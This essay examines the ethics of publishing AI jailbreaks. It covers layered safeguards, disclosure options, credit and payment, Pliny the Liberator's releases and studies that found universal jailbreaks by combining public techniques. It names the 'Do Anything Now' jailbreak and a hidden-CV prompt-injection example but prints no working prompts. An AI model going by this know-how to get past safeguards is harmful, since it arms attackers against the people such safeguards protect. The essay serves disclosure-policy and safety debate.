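# The ethics of releasing AI jailbreaks freely: credit, public benefit and misuse

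## What a jailbreak is and what releasing one can mean

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. People have been finding jailbreaks since ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some post theirs online, free for anyone to use, because they want the credit or think the public ought to have them. Others report them privately to the company behind the model, sell them, or tell nobody. People disagree about whether free posting serves the public or helps wrongdoers, partly because they use "jailbreak" and "release" to mean quite different things.

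### The safeguards around a model

Language models learn a lot in training that their developers don't want to make available to everyone. Much of it is both useful and dangerous. For example, a model that can help a company find and fix a vulnerability in its software can also help an intruder find it. Developers therefore put several layers of safeguards around a model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the layers around Claude Fable 5 in some detail.

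The developer first trains the model to decline dangerous requests, so a user who asks outright for help with a bomb should get a refusal. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, also screen the conversation as it happens and block the reply when the request or the answer looks harmful. When a request to Fable 5 triggers a classifier, the user gets a notice and a less capable model answers instead. The developer monitors for patterns of misuse after the fact. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly for this reason, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Finally, access rules determine who may use a model at all. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

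None of these layers is reliable alone, so developers stack them, an approach usually called "defence in depth". A user who talks the model past its training may still trigger a classifier, and if they get past both, monitoring may still detect them a week later. Developers also choose how strict to be. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls the safety margin, and accepted that this would frustrate ordinary users. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the most advanced systems and found that protection varied between companies and that every system could be bypassed in some way.

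### What counts as a jailbreak

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as an attack that a system's own user makes through prompts, "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". For the ethics of publishing, it is better to define a jailbreak by its effect than by intention, because a failed attempt doesn't help anyone misuse a model, and a jailbreak found by accident works just as well as one that took a month to develop. By this definition, a prompt stops being a jailbreak once the developer's safeguards block it, and it may never have been one for another company's model.

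Unlike a jailbreak, a software vulnerability is a mistake in code. David C discusses a classic case in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by building the query so that the database never treats a visitor's text as a command. A language model has no faulty line of code to rewrite. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a model learns from examples roughly which requests to refuse, and that no set of examples draws that boundary perfectly.

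A developer can still usually block a particular jailbreak once someone has reported it. When researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, a finding that led the US government to restrict the model in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier which, it says, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also caused more false alarms on routine coding work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are more optimistic, writing in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers before release.) But a developer can't promise that no similar jailbreak remains.

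People also say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, which the programmer Willison (2024) has complained about. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that somebody else's system will read. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it. The victim is the recruiter, who runs the system. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, the system gives him what he asked for, and the people who may get hurt are usually not involved in the exchange. An attack can combine the two by including a jailbreak in the injected text.

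Retraining a model is also not a jailbreak in this sense. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download and run a copy. Anyone with a copy of such an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing requests, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention. The developer can't monitor, patch or recall that copy. Once published, a retrained model therefore remains usable for as long as someone keeps the file, whereas a jailbreak for a model on the developer's own servers works only until the developer blocks it.

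### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifier's settings should have blocked as a safety margin, but that was very unlikely to hurt anyone. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks only a specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviours with one technique. The best-known early example, "Do Anything Now", was a passage of text that ChatGPT users could add to almost any forbidden request.

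The meaning of "universal" is not quite settled, so people can agree on the facts about a jailbreak and still disagree about whether it is universal. In its statement on Fable 5, Anthropic called a method universal if it opened up a wide range of cyber capabilities. CNAS uses levels of universality, and ranks a technique that works for many requests within one domain below one that works across several, such as hacking and biological weapons.

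Universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, at least for some systems, but people still find them. CNAS reports that more than 1,700 hours of testing in January 2026 produced no universal jailbreak for one of Anthropic's defences, and that in April AISI found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

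How much a jailbreak matters also depends on its uplift, meaning what it lets people do that they couldn't already do. In a draft framework for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw just before then, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious. A jailbreak that produced the same behaviour today would score zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

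### How much to tell, and whom

Suppose a hobbyist finds, over a weekend, a way of wording requests that gets one company's chatbot to help with most kinds of computer intrusion. The same wording also works on a rival company's chatbot, but less reliably. She can release the jailbreak in many ways, which differ in how much she reveals and to whom.

Releases differ first in how much detail they give. The least she can release is an announcement that the chatbot's safeguards against hacking fail. She might add the general class of technique, which gives specialists an idea of where to look. A description of the method lets a skilled reader rebuild it with some work, while a working prompt only has to be copied. If she is a programmer, she can also write a tool that produces new working prompts automatically, perhaps even after the company has blocked her original. CNAS distinguishes between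 a published technique and a published prompt when it grades how far a jailbreak has spread. The chatbot's answers are a separate matter, since they can be dangerous in anyone's hands whether or not the prompt still works.

She also has to decide whom to tell. The obvious choice is the company that makes the chatbot, because only that company can change its safeguards. Its rival needs to know as well. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Governments are a third possible audience, and some have staff for this work. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes a team that looks for weaknesses with developers, partly so that governments understand the risks. She could also share the finding with vetted researchers who study such failures.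 Or she could tell everyone, including the chatbot's users, journalists, people who defend networks and people who want to break into them.

Computer security treats who may see information as a separate question, and some documents carry a label from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) showing how far they may be shared. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, is marked TLP:CLEAR, which means that readers may share it with anybody. The question is less settled for jailbreaks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the NCSC and AISI have listed how public to make disclosure programmes among the questions that need more research.

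The hobbyist's choice can change how serious her finding is. Anthropic's draft framework scores a jailbreak on four measures. Her choice doesn't affect two of them, which are how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools and how many tasks it works on. The third is discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. This score is zero if a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential and the maximum if it is already public. The fourth is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and she raises that score if she packages her finding as a tool.

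### The options and their names

Most of the names for these choices come from computer security, where researchers and companies debated them for decades. CERT/CC, a centre that has handled reports of software flaws since 1988, distinguishes no disclosure, limited disclosure and full disclosure in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* Its handbook, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, covers coordinated disclosure, in which finders and companies work out the timing together. Here is what each option would mean for the hobbyist.

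| Option | Definition | What she hands over | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence (no disclosure) | The finder tells nobody | Nothing | Nobody |
| NDA-bound reporting | The finder tells the developer and signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to tell others | The working prompt and the chatbot's answers | One company |
| Coordinated (or "responsible") disclosure | The finder tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or a deadline | The working prompt at first, then as much as she decides to publish | The company, later everyone |
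| Limited disclosure | The finder publishes some of the facts and holds back what a reader would need to use the flaw | The failure and its general class | Everyone |
| Full disclosure | The finder publishes the flaw in usable detail without waiting for a fix | The method or the working prompt | Everyone at once |
| Private sale | The finder gives the flaw to a buyer for money | The working prompt or a tool | The buyer, and anyone the buyer passes it to |

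Coordinated disclosure is the only option in the table whose audience changes over time. The hobbyist first tells a single company, then tells the public after an embargo, an agreed period during which both sides keep quiet. In software, embargoes have typically lasted a few months.

Reporting under an NDA has no such second stage unless the company agrees to one. It often comes with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they report. To the public it looks like silence, and CERT/CC mentions NDAs under "no disclosure", but it does let one company repair its safeguards. The rival may be no better off. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether the NDAs in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes would let a participant warn another affected developer. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing and requires no NDA. Finders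 can alert other companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, so the programme belongs in the coordinated row.

Reporting to the company is also risky for the hobbyist, because testing a chatbot for harmful answers usually breaks its terms of use. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to ban or sue people who test and report in good faith.

The number of people who receive a jailbreak is a poor guide to how dangerous its release is. A private sale reaches about as few people as a report under an NDA, and the two differ morally mostly because of who those people are.

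Finally, free release means publishing a usable jailbreak to everyone without charge or conditions. It overlaps with full disclosure, which concerns how much detail is published and how soon. If the hobbyist posts her prompt tonight, she does both. If she instead tells both companies, waits until an agreed deadline, and then posts the prompt even though it still works on the rival's chatbot, that is coordinated disclosure ending in a free release.

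Defenders of free release argue that users, other developers and governments can judge and repair safeguards only when they can see them fail, and that publishing a jailbreak for free lets all of them see the failure at once. Critics argue that it also gives a working jailbreak to people who could not have made one themselves, possibly long before every affected developer has blocked it.

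## Payment, credit and motive in giving a jailbreak away

A finder who posts a jailbreak for free gives up whatever a developer or a criminal might have paid for it. That is a weak reason to think better of the release. People who give jailbreaks away often get something else in return, and most of what seems admirable about refusing money has little to do with the jailbreak being free.

### Three meanings of "free"

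"Free" can mean that readers pay nothing, that they may do what they like with the jailbreak, or that the finder owes nothing to a buyer. A typical free release meets all three conditions, but some releases meet only one or two. Someone might sell a collection of prompts to subscribers without restricting how they use it. Anthropic's unpaid programme for Fable 5 still requires finders to agree the timing of publication. A foundation could also pay a researcher's salary in advance and let her publish as she sees fit, in which case her jailbreaks would be free in all three senses even though she earns her living by finding them.

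Not having to pay matters most to readers with little money, including students and petty criminals. Critics of free release worry about unrestricted use, and a "for research only" notice wouldn't reassure them much, because the people they worry about would ignore it. Freedom from obligation matters to the finder because it lets her criticise the company, warn its rival or answer a journalist's questions. People who admire a finder for refusing money usually admire this independence, which she could have without publishing a working prompt.

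### Credit as a form of payment

Attention is the most common reward for people who find jailbreaks without being paid. Alex Albert, one of the first to become known for them, started a website in early 2023 where visitors could share prompts and vote on how well they worked. He told Fortune (2023) that his newsletter had several thousand followers within months. Such a following can later lead to contracts, job offers or grants. Albert also enjoyed the work, and compared a successful prompt to unlocking the next level of a video game.

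The sociologist Robert Merton described a similar bargain in science. A scientist who keeps a discovery secret has full control over it, but nobody knows he made it. Once he publishes, anyone can use the result, and all he keeps is the recognition that he found it first. Merton thought it paradoxical that scientists make a finding their own by giving it away. Recognition brings better jobs and more resources, which help with the next discovery, so those who are ahead tend to get further ahead. Something similar probably happens with jailbreaks, where a finder with a large following gets noticed for a routine result that a newcomer could post without getting any response.

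Merton's account explains both why people give away something they could sell and why credit can make them careless. Credit goes to whoever is first, so finders hurry. OpenAI presented GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and a working jailbreak was on X by 2:29 p.m., according to VentureBeat (2024). A finder who follows coordinated disclosure, reporting privately and waiting for a fix, risks losing the credit to somebody who posts in the meantime.

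Credit also requires proof. Scientists check each other's claims by reviewing papers or repeating experiments, which takes months. On social media, the quickest proof is a prompt that anyone can try or a screenshot of a shocking answer. Someone who wants credit for a jailbreak therefore has a reason to reveal more than is needed to warn people, and to show their most alarming example even if a less alarming one matters more.

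Developers could remove some of this pressure by crediting finders publicly, with the date each report arrived. A finder could then wait for the fix and still show she was first. But she would have to trust the company to describe her finding fairly, and many finders don't.

### Pliny the Liberator

The best-known person who gives jailbreaks away goes by Pliny the Liberator or Pliny the Prompter. He posted the GPT-4o jailbreak and has published others for models from most leading developers. Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he claimed to have got round Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its launch. He doesn't publish everything, and in July 2026 he decided to withhold a jailbreak.

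When VentureBeat asked him in 2024 why he does it, he first said that he hates being told he can't do something, and that a new jailbreak feels like a victory over all the researchers and resources on the other side. He also wants the public to see what current AI can do and to realise that guardrails and content filters are "relatively fruitless endeavors". He said jailbreaks also let people get harmless things that the filters block, such as jokes, songs and medical or financial analysis. He thinks taking the "chains" off AI might make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. To people who call jailbreaking dangerous, he replied that attacking the models is the best chance of finding harmful flaws and patching them in time.

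These reasons don't fit together very well. Getting developers to repair a flaw helps only if the safeguards are worth repairing, and Pliny thinks they are close to pointless. He also said that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever fully patched one of his jailbreaks, and that a few retries or a small change of wording would make an old one work again. VentureBeat, however, reported that OpenAI did patch the GPT-4o prompt. If Pliny is right, each release leaves a working tool in public hands and does the developers little good. The public would still learn that the safeguards fail, but he could show them that without publishing the prompt.

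He has a better defence of his early releases. Infobae, citing a Time magazine profile, reports that he began sharing his techniques publicly after several companies ignored his private warnings. That wouldn't justify skipping the private report to a company that does answer.

Pliny's quarrel with Anthropic was about data as well as money. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a model protected by its new classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, all about chemical weapons, and the aim was to beat every level with a single jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 exchanges. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes. On the opening day, VentureBeat reported that a fault in the interface had let several people, including Pliny, move up through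 the levels without jailbreaking anything. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the notes to a podcast interview with Pliny and his collaborator John V, lists further complaints about faulty judging and changing requirements. It also says that he wanted the data from the challenge open-sourced and sat out a $30,000 bounty. BT6, the group of 28 hackers he leads, isn't interested in other work either unless it can open-source the data.

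He had a point about who benefits, because Anthropic could learn something about how people attack its classifiers from every attempt, including the failed ones. The prize money works out at about 18 cents per exchange, and nearly all of the participants won nothing. But publishing the data would have been a poor remedy, because the challenge was about chemical weapons and the data would have included the successful attempts and possibly the model's answers. Sharing it with other developers and vetted researchers would have addressed much of the complaint, since Anthropic would no longer have been the only company to learn from it.

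Although Pliny refused that bounty, he told VentureBeat in 2024 that he did contract work, including some red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Infobae reports that the investor Marc Andreessen has supported him financially and that Pliny has worked with OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. Both claims deserve some caution because they come from a news report rather than from Pliny's own interviews. If they are true, his career looks much like the one Merton described: he gave the jailbreaks away, became famous for them, and the fame brought in money. Latent Space's notes mention that he and John V have also turned down paid work for businesses.

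### Does refusing money make the release better?

One argument for giving a jailbreak away is that a finder who takes no money stays independent of developers, avoids non-disclosure agreements, favours no single buyer and shows that she means well.

Independence is valuable because a finder who hopes for more work from a company has a reason to go easy on it. But her independence depends on all her sources of income, so turning down one bounty doesn't guarantee it. If Infobae is right about OpenAI, Pliny can refuse Anthropic's money and still have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors. An investor who supports a jailbreaker may have money in some of the companies whose models she attacks. Even a finder who relies only on her followers isn't fully independent, because they will want more jailbreaks.

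The argument about NDAs is stronger, but it is an argument against secrecy rather than against payment. A developer could pay for a jailbreak and let the finder talk about it, or pay nothing and demand silence anyway. If a bounty comes with an NDA, refusing the bounty preserves the finder's right to warn other companies and the public. She can warn them by saying that the safeguards fail and roughly how badly, so wanting to keep that right is not a reason to publish the prompt.

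A free release also favours no single buyer. This matters a lot if the buyer would be a spyware company or a government that wants to keep the flaw open, but much less if it would be the developer, which has a special claim to hear about the flaw first. Giving everyone the jailbreak at the same moment doesn't benefit everyone equally, because an attacker can use it within a minute, while a developer needs time to build and test a defence.

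Refusing money is some evidence of a good motive, because it rules out greed for that money. It doesn't rule out vanity, spite or the pleasure of winning, and Pliny is open about the last. Taking money from developers isn't proof of a bad motive either. Valen Tagliabue, a jailbreaker who studied psychology and cognitive science, reports his findings to the companies and has worked with AI labs. In his Guardian interview, as retold in LiFO's *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»*, he says that money isn't his main reason and that he wants the systems to become safer. Pliny and Tagliabue both say they want to expose dangers before criminals exploit them, but they release their findings in opposite ways, so a good motive evidently doesn't settle how to release a jailbreak.

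Releasing a jailbreak for free also makes it available to every attacker. Charging for it would at least keep out people with only a mild interest in causing trouble, but a price is a poor filter on its own, because a criminal who expects to profit from the jailbreak will outbid a curious student. The public's main protection in a sale is that the seller can choose the buyer, and a free release removes that protection too.

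### What happened when software researchers were paid

Computer security has some evidence on whether payment reduces harm. People who found software flaws traditionally reported them without pay to a body such as CERT/CC, which checked the report and warned the public. In the early 2000s, companies such as iDefense began paying the finders and passing the information to their own clients.

Economists were sceptical at first of paying for software flaws. In *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, Kannan and Telang (2005) used a mathematical model to compare a paid market for flaws with an unpaid system, and found that an unregulated market generally did worse. The intermediary had an incentive to leak flaws, because people have more reason to pay for early warning of a flaw if attackers know about it. The public did better when Kannan and Telang assumed that the intermediary couldn't or wouldn't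 leak, but even a regulated market beat the unpaid system only under certain conditions. In their model, a federally funded body always did better than the market.

Data on actual attacks gave a more favourable picture. Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, used two years of security alerts to compare flaws disclosed through paid programmes with flaws disclosed without payment. Ransbotham's doctoral thesis, *Acquisition and Diffusion of Technology Innovation* (2008), contains an early version of the work and describes the analysis in more detail. He first modelled which flaws went to the paid programmes, since these might have differed from the others to begin with. He then looked at whether attackers exploited a flaw, how soon, and how many alerts followed.

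Attackers were just as likely to exploit the paid disclosures eventually, but they were less likely to do so in the first week after disclosure, and the total number of alerts was lower. In a later version, published in 2012, the same three researchers also reported a lower risk of exploitation. The two results may be compatible, because a flaw that attackers exploit later is at lower risk on any given day.

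So any leaks by the middlemen were not enough to cancel the benefit. But the results don't show that payment itself caused the benefit, because the paid programmes also controlled who heard about a flaw and when. An unpaid programme with the same rules might have done as well. It is also unclear how far the results apply to jailbreaks. A week's delay might help a chatbot's developer more than an ordinary software maker, because the developer can change the safeguards for every user at once, while software customers each have to install a patch. But payment achieves nothing if the developer buys the report and doesn't fix the jailbreak.

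The evidence makes it hard to assume that releasing a jailbreak for free is the more public-spirited choice. Someone who reports it to the developer for payment may well prevent more attacks than someone who posts it publicly.

### How much the motive matters

Suppose two people post the same prompt at the same moment, one to protect the public and the other to embarrass a company. The prompt works equally well for anyone who copies it, so a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, will judge the two posts alike. She will still care about payment and credit, because they affect what finders do next. A bounty is good if it brings in reports before attackers find the same flaw, even if every finder is greedy. If a culture of admiring whoever posts first leads people to publish before a fix, she will think it bad, however sincere those people are. She may also want to know a finder's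 motive, since someone who enjoys embarrassing companies will probably do it again.

Kant separated whether an act is right from whether the person deserves moral credit for it. His example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because cheating would be bad for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing but deserves no moral credit, and the same goes for someone who reports a jailbreak only for the bounty. Kant treated fame similarly, writing that someone who acts from a love of honour may deserve praise and encouragement, but not esteem.

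A Kantian would decide whether the release is permissible by asking what principle the finder acts on and whether she could want everybody to act on it. "I will publish what people need to protect themselves" easily passes this test. "I will hand strangers a means of attack whenever it makes me better known" fails it, even if she turns down a fee, because she couldn't want to be exposed to other people who acted on that principle.

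A virtue ethicist asks what kind of person would release a jailbreak for free. Aristotle's generous person gives to the right people, in the right amount and at the right time, and someone who gives without regard to any of this is wasteful rather than generous. On this view, a finder who reports a jailbreak to every affected developer without charge is generous, but one who immediately gives it to the whole internet may not be. Aristotle also thought that people can want honour too little as well as too much. A finder can want recognition for careful work without being vain, though it is vain to publish early just to get ahead of a rival.

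Consequentialists, Kantians and virtue ethicists disagree about why motives matter, but none of them would treat a good motive as a sufficient excuse. A sincere finder can still do serious harm by releasing a jailbreak, and vanity doesn't rule out making the right choice.

### One jailbreak released in four ways

The hobbyist's jailbreak gets one company's chatbot to help with computer intrusion, and works less reliably on a rival's. She could sell it to the company for $10,000 under an NDA, sell it to a criminal for the same amount, post it under her own name, or post it anonymously.

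The two sales bring her the same money and no public credit, so the moral difference between them comes from who the buyer is. That difference would remain if she gave the jailbreak to either buyer for free. The company could still repair its safeguards, though she would have less reason to look for the next jailbreak, and the criminal's victims would suffer just as much.

In the criminal sale, payment matters as evidence of the buyer's intent. Someone who offers $10,000 for a hacking jailbreak plainly expects to use it, so the seller can't claim afterwards that she didn't know. In the sale to the company, the most doubtful part is the NDA, because it may stop her from warning the rival. Crediting her publicly after the fix would do the company little harm and would also alert the rival that something had happened.

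Someone who gives a jailbreak away can post it under her name or anonymously. Either way, she earns no money and the public gets the same prompt. Posting under her name gets her credit, and possibly work later on. The company can also ask her how she found the jailbreak, which may help with the repair, and people can blame her if things go badly. If she already has followers, the prompt will spread faster under her name, among both defenders and attackers. Posting anonymously removes the reward and most of the accountability. She no longer has a reason to race for credit, but readers can't tell whether she fears a ban or a lawsuit, or wants to do damage and get away with it.

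Selling to the criminal and posting under her own name are harder to compare. The criminal will keep the jailbreak secret, so it may keep working for months, whereas the company will see a public post and can start on a fix the same day. But the post also reaches many criminals who would never have found a seller, so it could do more harm than the sale if the company reacts slowly. The sale would still be the worse thing to do, because she would be taking money to knowingly help a particular person commit crimes. A defender of free release can fairly point to this difference, but it shows only that posting is better than selling to criminals, which is a low standard.

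### Whether a pseudonym gives credit without accountability

A lasting pseudonym such as Pliny's earns credit nearly as well as a real name. He has built a following under his pseudonym, and his Discord community has more than 20,000 members according to Infobae and 40,000 according to Latent Space. He also puts the name into some of his prompts, so copies of them credit him too.

It gives a weaker kind of accountability. People can question Pliny and judge his answers. When VentureBeat raised the scandal over AI-generated images of Taylor Swift, he asked who was responsible if someone requested "a pop star drinking" and the picture happened to look like her. Readers who find this evasive can think less of him. Developers can act against his accounts, though in 2024 he said he had received warnings but never a ban. His colleagues in BT6 can also hold him to a standard, since the group vets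 its members for integrity as well as skill.

Pliny could drop his pseudonym if it became a burden, but he would lose his following and probably some of his income. The more famous a pseudonym becomes, the more its owner has to lose by misusing it, whereas someone with a new account loses nothing by starting again under another name.

Jailbreak finders can have respectable reasons to use a pseudonym. Pliny told VentureBeat that, as far as he knew, there were no clear laws on jailbreaking, which made it hard to know what to worry about. Without a safe harbour, a finder who uses her real name takes a legal risk even if she behaves well. A trusted third party, such as a university or a body like CERT/CC, could hold a finder's real identity in confidence and reveal it only under agreed conditions. Without such an arrangement, a pseudonymous finder is more accountable to his paying clients, who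 must have some way to reach him, than to someone attacked with the help of one of his prompts, who would have trouble even finding out whom to sue.

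## The argument that free disclosure is a public good

Defenders of free release sometimes call a published jailbreak a public good. In ordinary speech, the term means something that benefits the public. Economists define it more narrowly. A published jailbreak fits their definition quite well but can still cause more harm than good.

### What economists mean by the term

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. The textbook example is a lighthouse. A ship that steers by the light leaves just as much for the next ship, and the keeper can't hide it from captains who haven't paid.

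A jailbreak posted on a public website has both properties of a public good. Ten thousand people can copy the prompt without using it up, and once the copies have spread, the finder can't choose who gets one, even if she deletes her post. Neither property holds perfectly. Heavy use makes the developer more likely to notice the jailbreak, so use by some people can make it less useful to others. The developer can also exclude everyone at once by blocking the prompt on its own servers.

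A public good is available to everyone, so a freely released jailbreak is available to attackers too. A lighthouse also guides smugglers, but people accept that because most crews are honest and need the light. The proportion of honest users is lower for a jailbreak that helps with computer intrusion. Some honest people will use it, such as a network administrator whose harmless question the filters had blocked. But most of the public has no use for the prompt itself and benefits, if at all, from what other people do after seeing it.

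Calling a jailbreak a public good can't be a reason to publish it, because it becomes a public good only when the finder publishes it. As long as only she knows the jailbreak, she can exclude everyone else from it.

Publication may also produce two other public goods, the knowledge that a company's safeguards fail and, once the company repairs them, better safeguards. Better safeguards protect a hospital from an intruder even if nobody there has heard of the jailbreak. Defenders of free release mostly have these benefits in mind, so they need to show that publishing a working prompt is a good way to get them.

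Fixing a jailbreak also hurts people who hoard it. If a spyware company has been using the technique in secret, the technique stops working once the developer blocks it. Hoarded software flaws can stay useful for years. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) analysed more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) that a private group had collected over 14 years, all for flaws that had no public fix when the group found them. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half. Publishing the flaws would probably have made many of the exploits useless sooner. But a private report that led to a fix would have had the same effect without giving the flaw to anyone new. Publication is better than a private report only if the developer would otherwise have done nothing or taken much longer.

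### The argument in five premises

Defenders of free release rarely set out their whole argument. A fair reconstruction would be:

1. Publicity makes developers fix flaws.
2. Attackers already have the technique, so publication gives them little.
3. Other researchers need the technique to build and check defences.
4. Users and policymakers have a right to know how weak the safeguards are.
5. Markets supply too little of this knowledge, and people who publish without pay make up some of the shortfall.

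On this view, publishing a jailbreak for free does the public a service. The argument depends most on the claim about attackers, because it is the only premise that deals with the harm rather than the benefits.

### Whether publicity gets flaws fixed

There is good evidence from software that publicity speeds up repairs. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published software flaws, to see how quickly companies released patches. They found that disclosure raised the chance of a patch at any given moment to nearly two and a half times what it was. For example, if a company has a 1% chance each day of patching a flaw that is still secret, the patch will take 100 days on average. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 2.5%, the average falls to 40 days.

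Companies also patched faster when a flaw was severe or when CERT/CC had disclosed it. They may take an announcement from a well-known body more seriously than a stranger's post, though CERT/CC may also have picked flaws that companies were readier to fix. Either way, the figure of two and a half is not a reliable prediction for a prompt that someone posts on X.

Even 40 days is a long time to leave a working prompt in public. If the developer would have acted on a private report, the public could have had the same repair without that risk. The result from Arora and colleagues therefore supports publication mainly as a threat against slow companies. A finder can make that threat by setting a deadline and publishing only if the company misses it.

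Publicizing a jailbreak also may not get the underlying technique blocked. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four leading models with jailbreaks built from 67 simpler techniques, most of them from published research, code repositories and online communities. They mostly adapted these techniques rather than copying prompts word for word, because they expected developers to have blocked the exact prompts that had circulated widely. Publicity seems to get well-known prompts blocked, but two of the four models still failed badly against adapted versions of publicly available techniques.

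The other two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted everything in the test. All four developers could read the same forums and papers, so publicity alone can't explain the difference. Timm and colleagues attribute it to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. The steady publication of jailbreaks may have prompted Anthropic and OpenAI to do that work, but it evidently didn't prompt the other two developers to do enough.

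### Whether attackers already have it

If attackers already knew about most flaws, publishing one would do the public little harm. Researchers have tried to measure this for software by counting how often two people find the same flaw independently, which they call rediscovery or collision.

In the private collection that Ablon and Bogart studied, outsiders found and disclosed under 1% of the flaws within 90 days, about 5.7% within a year and 40% over the whole 14 years. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher overall rate of 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android phones. They first published a range of 15% to 20%, but revised the paper after Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, announced two mistakes.

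The two studies' results may differ because they looked at different kinds of flaw. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who build exploits in private look for different flaws and use different methods than people who hunt for flaws to report. Both studies also miss some rediscoveries, since a criminal who finds a flaw has good reason to keep it secret, so the true rates are probably higher. But on the published figures, the assumption that attackers already have a given software flaw is wrong most of the time, and the rates would have to be several times higher before it was safe to make about a typical flaw.

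Jailbreaks look different, at least for some models. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of their techniques and 500 that an experienced tester had put together by hand. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's figure of "tens to hundreds" of universal jailbreaks comes from this research.

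| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs assume an attacker who has the researchers' own software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would spend. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, so the zeros show only that this model resists cheap combinations of familiar techniques.

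The test didn't measure how often people rediscover the same jailbreak. They seldom would, because there are more than a hundred million possible combinations. But an attacker can use any jailbreak that gets him the answers he wants, and for Grok 4.5 more than three quarters of the expert's attempts would have been good enough. The useful measure for jailbreaks is therefore how much time and skill an attacker would need to find one as good as the hobbyist's, rather than the rediscovery rate.

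The claim that attackers already have the technique is most plausible for models that everybody knows are weakly protected, because a skilled attacker can break them so easily that one more published prompt hardly helps him. Working universal jailbreaks for well-protected models are rare, and publishing one could save an attacker thousands of dollars or give him something he would never have found. The claim is least likely to be true for these models, whose jailbreaks also earn their finders the most credit.

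Even for a weak model, attackers range in ability from an experienced criminal who may already have a dozen jailbreaks to an angry teenager who has none.

### Whether removing one flaw makes anyone safer

In 2005, the security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* whether finding and fixing software flaws was worth the trouble. Disclosing a flaw tells every attacker about it, and some will use it against customers who haven't installed the patch. In return, the public avoids the attacks that would have happened if an attacker had found the same flaw independently. If a program contains a great many flaws, an attacker is unlikely to find that particular one, and can use another once it is fixed. Rescorla found little evidence that fixing flaws in widely used programs was reducing the number left.

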